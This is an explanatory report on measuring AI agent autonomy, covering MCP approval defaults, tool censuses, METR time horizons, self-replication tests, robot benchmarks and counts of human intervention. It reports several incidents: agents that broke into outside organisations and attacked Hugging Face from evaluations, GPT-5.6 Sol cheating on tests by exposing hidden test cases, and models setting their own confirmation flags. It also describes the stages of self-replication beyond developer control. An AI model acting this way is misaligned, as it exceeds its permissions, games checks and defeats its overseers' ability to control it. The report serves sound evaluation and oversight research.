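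The most useful finding may be that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. More than 2,300 other projects on GitHub depended on AutoGen at the time, so changing one framework's defaults could affect the autonomy granted to many agents.

### Permission to act

The most important of these defaults is whether a person must approve a tool call. Researchers can now study this default on a much larger scale because most agents connect to tools in the same way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, lets a developer wrap a service such as a calendar or a database in a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. The application that runs the model, called the host, forwards the model's calls to the server.

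Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host can ask the user before it forwards a tool call, or the server can send a question back for the host to show the user. The MCP specification states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call, but nothing enforces this.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, inspected the code of both tools and the host software that calls them. They focused on destructive tools, which can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry, they estimate that 90% of such tools have no confirmation step of their own. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32, including AutoGen, have no approval step unless someone adds one. When they paired destructive tools with the 25 finished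 applications among the 41, neither the tool nor the application required a person's approval in 60.7% of the pairs.

That percentage depends heavily on the choice of products. It falls to 47.5% when Yao and colleagues add seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, which they coded from documentation. It also gives every application equal weight, regardless of how many users it has. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) took a broader sample of 1,723 applications from GitHub and found that 37.2% make the agent wait for approval before it uses a tool. Nine (36%) of the 25 applications that Yao and colleagues examined have some kind of check by default, although in one of them an AI classifier makes the decision. The two studies define approval differently, but such close results are encouraging. Logging was far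 more common, at 90.8% of the applications in the larger sample, so most of these applications let people find out what an agent did but not prevent it.

Yao and colleagues also checked their reading of the code against running software, which the AutoGen study had not done. They asked agents on seven hosts to delete a note from a harmless test server. The results matched the code, except that the released version of one host lacked a feature. In one version of the test, the tool required a confirmation flag, and on five of the hosts the model set the flag itself. A reviewer could therefore correctly record "confirmation required" from that tool's code and still be wrong to conclude that a human had to approve the deletion.

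If every host asked for approval unless a tool's developer had labelled it safe, the share of destructive pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would have to approve calls in 82.6% of the pairs where the tool looks destructive but isn't, up from 32.5%. People who see that many prompts may start to approve them without reading them.

The labels are not very informative either. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no safety labels on 58.8% of the tools in a random draw of 2,766. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), which covers a different set of servers, found the "destructive" field on 65.8% of tools. However, the field means nothing for a tool already marked read-only, and only 12.9% of tools had a label that distinguished destructive from non-destructive writing. Because developers label their own tools, counting labels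 would mostly measure how developers fill them in. Under the MCP specification, hosts should not trust the labels unless they trust the server.

### A census of tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracks the action space of agents in general, using 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Merlin Stein, who co-led the AutoGen study, works at the UK government's AI Security Institute and carried out the project partly to help the Bank of England watch for agents that make payments. The paper does not claim to measure autonomy, which depends on how people configure an agent rather than on which tools it has.

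Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, first classified each tool by its direct impact. Perception tools read data, for example when an agent searches for concert tickets. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and simulators, analyse or plan. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

The model also classified servers by the environment they open to an agent. A server that can only send cryptocurrency through one company's service opens a constrained environment. One that controls a mouse or a web browser opens an unconstrained one, since the agent can then use almost anything a person at the same computer could.

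To estimate the stakes, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks by choosing first among 12 broad categories, then among the clusters in that category, and finally among the tasks in that cluster. Each task belongs to an occupation, and O\*NET includes survey answers from workers in that occupation about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. The answers give a score from 0 to 100. Stein counts scores below 50 as low stakes and scores above 75 as high.

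The main result is that action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (*How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, gives the starting figure as 24%.) Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the growth mainly to tools for controlling browsers and whole computers. Tools for unconstrained environments grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, and about half are for perception, so people seem to download action tools much more than their share of published tools would suggest.

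Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance is an exception, with more tools in high-stakes occupations than expected. The number of servers that handle payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### Tools that move things

Stein's division into perception, reasoning and action comes from a taxonomy in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it in August 2025, after a workshop with about 140 experts. The taxonomy divides action tools into seven types, including running code, computer use and human interaction. Another type is "physical extensions", whose examples are a robotic arm, laboratory tools in a factory setting and a robot in an open environment. Unlike NIST's definition of operational technology, the taxonomy separates monitoring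 from control, because it puts sensors that observe the physical world under perception.

Developers are already using MCP to connect agents to physical equipment. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) describes "gateway" servers that pass an agent's calls on to the control systems of factory equipment. *NIMO Controller* (2026) presents a system that lets an agent reach robots and instruments in automated laboratories through such servers. The system did not yet authenticate whoever connected to it, and its developers recommended using it over a secure private network or an encrypted connection.

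Stein's figures suggest that few public tools act on physical systems. The collection has 664 tools for industrial and agricultural processes, 199 for energy and 1,358 for transport and logistics. Together these make up about 1.3% of the total, and each category accounts for less than 1% of downloads. These counts are only a rough guide to the number of physical tools, because a program that plans delivery routes counts towards transport although it moves nothing, while a tool that controls a laboratory robot would probably count towards scientific research. Factories also have little reason to publish the tools that run their machines, so a census of public repositories is likely to miss many of the most important ones.

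The category is also very broad. It groups a small robotic arm with a robot that moves among people, and does not indicate what either could do to the process or the people around it. Workshop participants had suggested classifying tools by how severe their possible harm is and whether their effects can be reversed, but both depend on where people use the tool. NIST instead offered a second taxonomy, based on access, which distinguishes read-only tools from those with limited or full write access, and trusted environments from untrusted ones such as the open internet.

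### Are the figures valid?

Stein's study counts how often tools are downloaded, not how often agents call them. An agent that starts on a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each time, while one that works from a saved copy adds none, however often it uses the tool. Servers that run remotely may need no download. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about one in five, to download records, and warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

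Stein also estimates tool downloads from server downloads by assuming that each installation of a server means one use of every tool on it, which gives more weight to servers with many tools. Suppose 100 people install a browser server with 20 action tools, and another 100 install a search server with a single perception tool. Action tools would make up 2,000 of the 2,100 tool downloads, or 95%, even though half of the installations are for searching. If servers for controlling browsers and computers tend to have many tools, some of the rise from 27% to 65% comes from this assumption.

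On NPM, one of the two download sites in the study, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, so misclassifying one of them could noticeably change the result. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for the older servers, so the figures for late 2024 rely on tool lists from much later. The move towards action tools is probably real, because it also appears strongly among company servers, but its size is uncertain.

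Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning checked the classifications without seeing the model's answers. Eight of them labelled 100 tools each, and six labelled 100 servers each. For direct impact, they agreed with the model 81% of the time, and kappa among the human raters was 0.7, which is good for this kind of work. For constrained and unconstrained environments, agreement with the model was 72% and kappa was 0.3. For the kind of work a server supports, agreement with the model was 78% and kappa was 0.32. Most servers are for software, so raters will often agree by chance, which lowers kappa. Kappa was higher, at 0.57, when they judged individual tools. The main trend uses direct impact, the most reliable of the three labels. The measured growth in tools for unconstrained environments is less certain because the human raters often disagreed about which environments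 were constrained.

A more basic flaw is that the stakes score is assigned to an occupation rather than an action. A tool that cleans up medical images may get a doctor's score even though it can't prescribe anything, and Stein notes that tools in high-stakes occupations usually support less important parts of the job. At a water works, a tool that reads a gauge and a tool that opens a valve could both get the score for plant operators. Anthropic's ratings of individual tool calls avoid this problem. O\*NET's question is also about the effect on other people and on an employer's reputation and money, and doesn't mention physical damage or whether anyone could undo it.

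### The water works again

The water-works agent makes 200 tool calls a day. Of these, 30 (15%) are writes, and 24 of the writes (80%) need no approval. The 15% describes how the agent uses its action space, and the 80% describes its granted autonomy. The plant would sound cautious if a report gave only the 15%, and reckless if it gave only the 80%.

The 15% can also change easily without any change in the risk. If the agent read its sensors more often and made 1,000 calls a day, the same 30 writes would be only 3% of the total. It would still make 24 unapproved writes a day, and each one could still flood a tank. The count of unapproved writes is more useful than either percentage for comparing two plants, though it would need to come with some measure of what each write can do.

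Counting tools instead of calls produces stranger results. Suppose the plant's developers provide one tool for each of the 30 sensors, one for analysis, and one each for the pump and the valve. Only two of the 33 tools, about 6%, are action tools. If a single tool can read any sensor, two of the four tools are action tools, even though the agent can do exactly the same things. Stein's method would count the two versions differently because it gives every tool on a downloaded server equal weight.

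The scoring rule for AutoGen would give the agent the middle grade for human involvement, because the agent requests approval for some writes and not others. The grade would be the same whether the operator approved 29 of the 30 writes or only one. A reviewer also could not calculate the 80% from the code alone. The code sends one write every four hours to the operator, but the number of other writes depends on how the agent behaves, and only the plant's log records that number. The reviewer would also miss the float switch, which is not part of the agent's software.

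### When agents exceed their permissions

All these methods assume that an agent stays within the limits its developers have set. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. OpenAI found that supposedly isolated agents in one of its own evaluations had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. No one had authorised the agents to act against any of these organisations.

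A list of permissions describes what developers intended an agent to be able to do, but the technical barriers around the agent may not match it. Checking those barriers requires testing the actual system, including the network it runs on. The gap is likely to be largest for agents that can run code or control a browser, because each of these tools is a single entry on the list but has too many possible uses to write down. Stein expects lists of tools to become less informative as these general tools spread, and thinks the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed. In February 2026, 62% of new MCP servers already showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped write them.

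When an agent has only narrow tools, a list of them is much closer to a complete description of what it can do. If the water-works agent can only read sensors, analyse data and set the pump and valve, an engineer can check all 16 combinations of settings in an afternoon. Giving it a tool that runs code adds only one line to the list, but the agent may then be able to reach any other controller on the plant's network, and the 16 combinations no longer describe what it can do.

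## Testing what models can do without help, on computers and with robots

A list of an agent's tools shows what it can reach, but not how well it would use them. An agent with access to every controller in a plant might still fail to log in to the first one. In capability tests, researchers give a model a task and the tools it needs, let it work without help and check the result. This measures the model's capability for autonomy, regardless of what permissions a customer later grants. Such tests have produced a long series of figures for work on computers, with well-studied flaws, but only scattered experiments have tested work with robots, and most were small.

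### How METR's time horizon works

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. The tasks range from looking up a fact to projects that take a person a working day or more, and a program scores the answers.

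Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes messages back and forth, and runs it on every task. Each model now gets six independent runs per task, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The original method used about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success to the length of the task. If p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

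ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The computer finds the α and β that best match each model's results, giving less weight to large families of similar tasks. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the time horizon is the t at which α equals β × log₂(t).

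For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original set of tasks. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. This means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

The rest of the curve follows from these two points. On this curve, the model has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 33% for a 16-hour task. Its predicted success rate reaches 95% only for tasks of under two minutes, and 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. The seven-second estimate is unreliable because it lies far from the data that determine the curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few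 broken tasks could distort the result.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which kind of task they have can therefore do much better than the average suggests.

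### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. The figures below for the first five models come from its announcement and do not include a March correction that lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
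| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Since 2019, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 196 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. The acceleration depends partly on which tasks METR uses. On its original set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

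Individual models' horizons changed much more than the trend did. GPT-5's rose 55% with the change of tasks, while that of a later version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The software that runs the tests also affects the results. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks, 78 minutes when METR repeated them on a different testing platform, and 121 minutes on the new tasks. Most of these changes lie within the confidence intervals, but a rule for models with horizons above 90 minutes would have applied to o3 in only two of the three tests.

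### The ceiling

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide because the benchmark was nearly exhausted. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought that was much too low.

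When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. The series on those tasks ends with that model. Lee (2026) had already pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

The next difficulty was cheating. In June, METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and scored attempts to cheat. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests its answer had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model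 it had tested on the same scaffold, though it noted that the wording of the scaffold's prompts can affect the rate.

The way researchers score cheating can greatly change the measured time horizon. Suppose that, on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in the other 30%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the researchers discard the runs with cheating. Using the slope worked out for Claude Opus 4.5, the difference between 40% and 70% corresponds to three doublings of task length. If cheating shifted the odds equally at every length, counting it as success would therefore make the horizon eight times as long as counting it as failure.

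Neither rule suits every purpose. Counting a run that cheats as a success overstates the model's skill, because the run doesn't show that the model can do the task. But scoring it as an ordinary failure hides that the model found and exploited a hole in its test environment, which takes considerable skill of another kind and matters for autonomy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face from inside an evaluation are a reason to report cheating separately from the horizon.

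METR has since moved towards other kinds of test. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

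### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

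The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task in METR's set is not much harder for AI models than a two-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Part of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 took place on this easy stretch. The finding supports the sceptics' case less than it may seem to, because all the leading models are now well beyond it, where each doubling represents more progress. The finding also weakens the worked example, because the 27-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 at 80% success falls at the edge of the flat region. Where a model's success rate barely changes with task length, a small error in the rate makes a big difference to the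 horizon.

For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate of how long a human would take instead of timing people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR did time were a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long for experts, because the people it hires lack context on each task, as a new employee or freelancer would. If every time were twice as long as it should be, all the horizons would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, which is quite possible, since knowing a project well probably saves more time on a day's work than on a ten-minute fix.

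### What a long horizon says about autonomy

METR presents the horizon as a measure of autonomous capabilities, but it is measured in human working time, not in how long an agent can run alone. A long job made of short pieces does not count as a long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times.

This matters for machines that run continuously. The agent at the invented water works must make 30 small changes a day for years, each of which would take a person little time. If it gets 99.9% of them right, it will still make about 11 wrong changes a year. The time horizon does not measure whether the agent is that reliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains more generally that a 50% success rate is a low bar when reliability is the main weakness of these systems. The 80% horizon only partly addresses this complaint.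 It shows a similar trend at a lower level, about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but an agent that got one change in five wrong would soon flood the plant.

METR's tasks are also less demanding than much real work. METR has acknowledged, in a list that Witkin quotes, that the tasks involve no other autonomous agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and seldom penalize a single mistake. A model can usually try again after a failure. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it.

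The horizon may also not measure anything specific to working alone. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five extra points on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. If the two move together so closely, the horizon may be little more than general capability expressed in hours. That is acceptable in a measure of capability for autonomy, but it would be a mistake to count the horizon and a general benchmark as two separate warnings about a model.

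Naam mainly argues that the horizon overstates what agents achieve in real work. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from the general index, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

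Part of the gap comes from how the two sets of tasks are timed. The companies' researchers know their own projects, and Naam accepts that an expert could be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR hires. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. His comparison uses extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones, and nobody chose the tasks at the two companies to be a fair sample. The comparison is good evidence that a company cannot hand over many hours of ordinary work to a model just because its horizon is many hours long, but weaker evidence of the gap's exact size.

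### The component skills of self-replication

Testers can choose one dangerous outcome and measure the skills it would require, instead of measuring how long a task a model can manage. The UK AI Security Institute did this for self-replication, in which an agent copies itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control. If an agent managed this, the developer could no longer limit the copy's permissions, require approval for its actions or shut it down.

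The institute's RepliBench (2025) divides self-replication into obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The institute tested five models on 20 families of tasks, many with easier and harder versions. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

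RepliBench allows ten attempts, which makes its standard much easier to meet than METR's. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a threat like self-replication, where an agent might get many tries and need only one to work, but RepliBench scores are therefore not comparable with METR's time horizons.

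The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. But a model can score well on each stage and still be unlikely to complete the whole process. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four necessary stages, and no retries, would complete all four only 13% of the time. If it always failed one stage, it could never finish without a person's help. Tests of separate skills are therefore best at showing which obstacles remain, and evaluators should worry most when models overcome the last one.

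### Giving a model a robot

There are fewer tests with robots, and not all of them measure what a model can do without help. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helped people work with a robot. Eight employees with no robotics expertise formed two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team spent a day trying to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. They started with the manufacturer's controller, then connected their own computers to the robot and its sensors, and finally tried to program it to find and fetch the ball by itself.

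The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half the time. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball fully on its own, though the Claude team came close. The Claude team also had the day's only near-accident, when it sent its robot forward without allowing for the length of the room and the organisers had to grab the robot before it hit the other team's table. With only two teams, the difference in results could easily be due to who was on them, and the company that ran the experiment sells the model. The experiment also measured how much the model helped people, not how well it could act on its own. It is still relevant to physical risk, because it suggests that a model can help people go from unboxing a robot to controlling it with software more quickly.

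Butter-Bench (2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested how well language models could steer a robot vacuum cleaner through the parts of a household errand, delivering butter to someone who asked for it. For example, the models had to work out which package was likely to contain the butter and notice when the person had moved. The vacuum cleaner controlled its own wheels, so the test covered planning and common sense instead of fine motor control. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the work, compared with an average of 95% for people who controlled the same robot. The models had the most trouble planning movements with several steps and understanding what people wanted. A version of Gemini that Google had trained specially for robots did no better than the general one.

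These scores are for 2025 models, and later models may well do better. The human score of 95% is more lasting evidence, because it shows that the robot could do the job and that the models' decisions caused most of the failures.

Other benchmarks test whether a model will refuse a dangerous instruction, usually in simulation. SafeAgentBench (2024) has 750 tasks in a simulated home, many of them hazardous. Even the most cautious agents tested refused at most about a tenth of the hazardous ones. In *From bits to atoms* (2026), Tuo Feng, Yue Zhang and colleagues survey safety in robots that use AI. They explain that filters designed for chatbots do badly with robots because an instruction can contain no harmful words and still lead to a dangerous movement. A filter that reads text does not check whether the movement is safe for that machine in that room. The researchers want benchmarks in which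 the robot has to deal with how its surroundings respond to its actions. They also propose measuring how often and how quickly a robot recovers when testers introduce a fault, which a completion rate leaves out.

### How long a laboratory runs by itself

The run times of self-driving laboratories come closest to measuring physical autonomy in hours. In these laboratories, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger and colleagues, 2020) describes a wheeled robot that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments and performed 688 experiments in eight days while searching for a better catalyst. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders, ran for 17 days in 2023. Its developers first reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds, but other chemists disputed whether the products were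 new.

Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science*, recommend that every self-driving laboratory report its operational lifetime. They distinguish demonstrated lifetime from theoretical lifetime, and the time a laboratory runs unassisted from the time it runs with people helping. If a laboratory ran for a month but needed a fresh bottle of a chemical every two days, its demonstrated unassisted lifetime would be two days and its assisted lifetime a month. Reporting only the month would leave out about 14 visits from a technician.

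Unlike METR's horizon, unassisted lifetime measures real running time with real equipment. However, it may depend more on the equipment than on the AI. A larger bottle would lengthen it without making the software any more capable. The robotic chemist chose its experiments with an optimisation program, not a general-purpose model, and only within a set of ingredients that people had picked. Even a thermostat can run for ten years without help, so a long unassisted lifetime doesn't show that a system is highly capable. The measure is most useful for comparing laboratories that do similar work, when reported with a description of what stopped each run.

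### From the screen to the body

No general time horizon exists for physical tasks. The nearest attempt is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extends the method to areas including self-driving cars and agents that operate a computer through its screen. METR warns that much of this data is less robust than the data from its software tests. It found that horizons grew exponentially in the other areas too, but their lengths differed greatly, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Driving is also a poor proxy for handling objects, and driving data often rely on drivers' interventions, which are also a flawed measure.

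Nobody has built a physical version, probably in part because running it would take so much time and labor. A METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, which a company's computers can in theory finish in a day by doing many at once. If each run took an hour, a single robot would need six weeks of work around the clock, and someone would have to reset the room after every run. Simulation avoids these problems, but the result depends on how well the simulator copies friction, breakage and human behavior.

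Without such a series, it is hard to tell how well a model's performance on computer tasks predicts its performance with a robot. Three models appear in both Butter-Bench and METR's original series. GPT-5 had the longest horizon, at 138 minutes, but scored 30% with the robot, while Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes and scored 37%. Grok 4 had almost the same horizon as Claude Opus 4.1, at 109 minutes, but scored only 23%. An evaluator who picked the model with the longest horizon would therefore have missed the best of the three for the robot. However, three models are far too few to establish a correlation, and their confidence intervals on METR's tasks overlap almost completely.

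The link should be stronger where the physical task consists mostly of software. An agent at the water works operates the pump by sending a number to a controller, much as it would in one of METR's tests, and reliable machinery carries out the command. A model with a long horizon could plausibly learn to run such a plant, or to misuse it, without the spatial skill that Butter-Bench requires. Its software skills would transfer, but its habit of trying something and correcting mistakes afterwards might not. Tuo Feng and colleagues note that physical dynamics can amplify an error before anyone corrects it, and a tank that overflows in 40 minutes leaves little time for a second attempt.

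## Counting human intervention when agents are in use

Capability tests are designed to exclude people. Researchers who want to learn how much autonomy an agent exercises in real work have to study records of its use and count the interventions, meaning the times a person approves, corrects, interrupts or takes over from it. Counting is easy where the software keeps a log, but a low count is harder to interpret, because people may leave an agent alone when it works well, when they trust it too much or when they have stopped watching.

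### Neglect time and fan-out

Robotics researchers met this problem long before AI agents existed. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall developed measures for people who operate several robots at once. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time (they called it interaction effort, or IE) is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Together they give the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

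attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

Fan-out is the inverse, (IE + NT) / IE. It estimates how many such robots one person could run.

At the invented water works, the operator spends ten minutes on a review every four hours. If NT is 230 minutes and IE is 10 minutes, the attention demand is 10/240, or 0.042, and the fan-out is 24, so one person could apparently run 24 such plants.

Giving one operator 24 plants would be a bad idea in practice. The plants would fill every minute of the shift, and if they all sent their requests at midnight, the last would wait 230 minutes for an answer. The neglect time of 230 minutes also comes from a timetable, not from how long a plant runs acceptably without attention. A wrong setting floods a tank in 40 minutes, so an operator who wanted to catch bad changes in time would have to check each plant at least that often. If each check still took ten minutes,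 the demand would be 0.25 and the fan-out only 4.

Neglect time works best for machines that get gradually worse, such as a robot that drifts off course. An agent that makes one disastrous change a year has an average neglect time of many months, but an operator who relies on that average could be away when the change happens.

Fan-out is a theoretical limit, but companies have begun to publish how many agents their staff actually run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday here means eight hours, so one agent running around the clock would count as three agent-workdays each day. The figure therefore does not show that a typical researcher supervises three agents at a time. Use was also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at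 OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

### What the records of Claude Code show

The most detailed intervention counts for an AI agent come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

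The growth in the 99.9th percentile is real, but it describes only the most ambitious uses of the product, since just one turn in a thousand is longer than that. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable.

Turn length also depends on how fast the model works. Anthropic sells a fast mode that makes one model generate output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent only on generating output would take 18 minutes in this mode, so the agent would look less autonomous even though it had done the same work with no more help. Splitting the work among sub-agents has a similar effect.

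Counting actions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten actions by Claude on average, and sometimes to more than 100. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

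This division of labour is more informative than the length of a turn, because it shows what kind of control people keep. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

But the number of actions per prompt depends partly on the user's expertise. Sessions with novices averaged about five actions per prompt, and sessions with experts about 12. Much of this gap arises because experts bring different tasks. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions per prompt, or about 41% in all. Training a company's staff could therefore raise this measure of autonomy even if its agents stayed the same.

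The June study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Those runs probably have the least human involvement, so the study's averages likely understate how autonomously people use Claude Code overall.

### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

As Claude Code users gain experience, they roughly double their use of full automatic approval, but they also interrupt more. Users with around ten sessions interrupt 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt around 9%. Users who approve each action beforehand have little reason to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, but those who let the agent run have to stop it when it goes wrong.

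Suppose an agent takes ten actions per turn. Over 100 turns, a beginner who approves every action and interrupts 5% of turns intervenes 1,005 times. An experienced user who approves nothing and interrupts 9% of turns intervenes nine times. Between the beginner and the experienced user, oversight appears to disappear if measured by approvals, nearly double if measured by interruptions, and fall by 99% if measured by total interventions. None of these counts shows which user would be more likely to notice a dangerous action.

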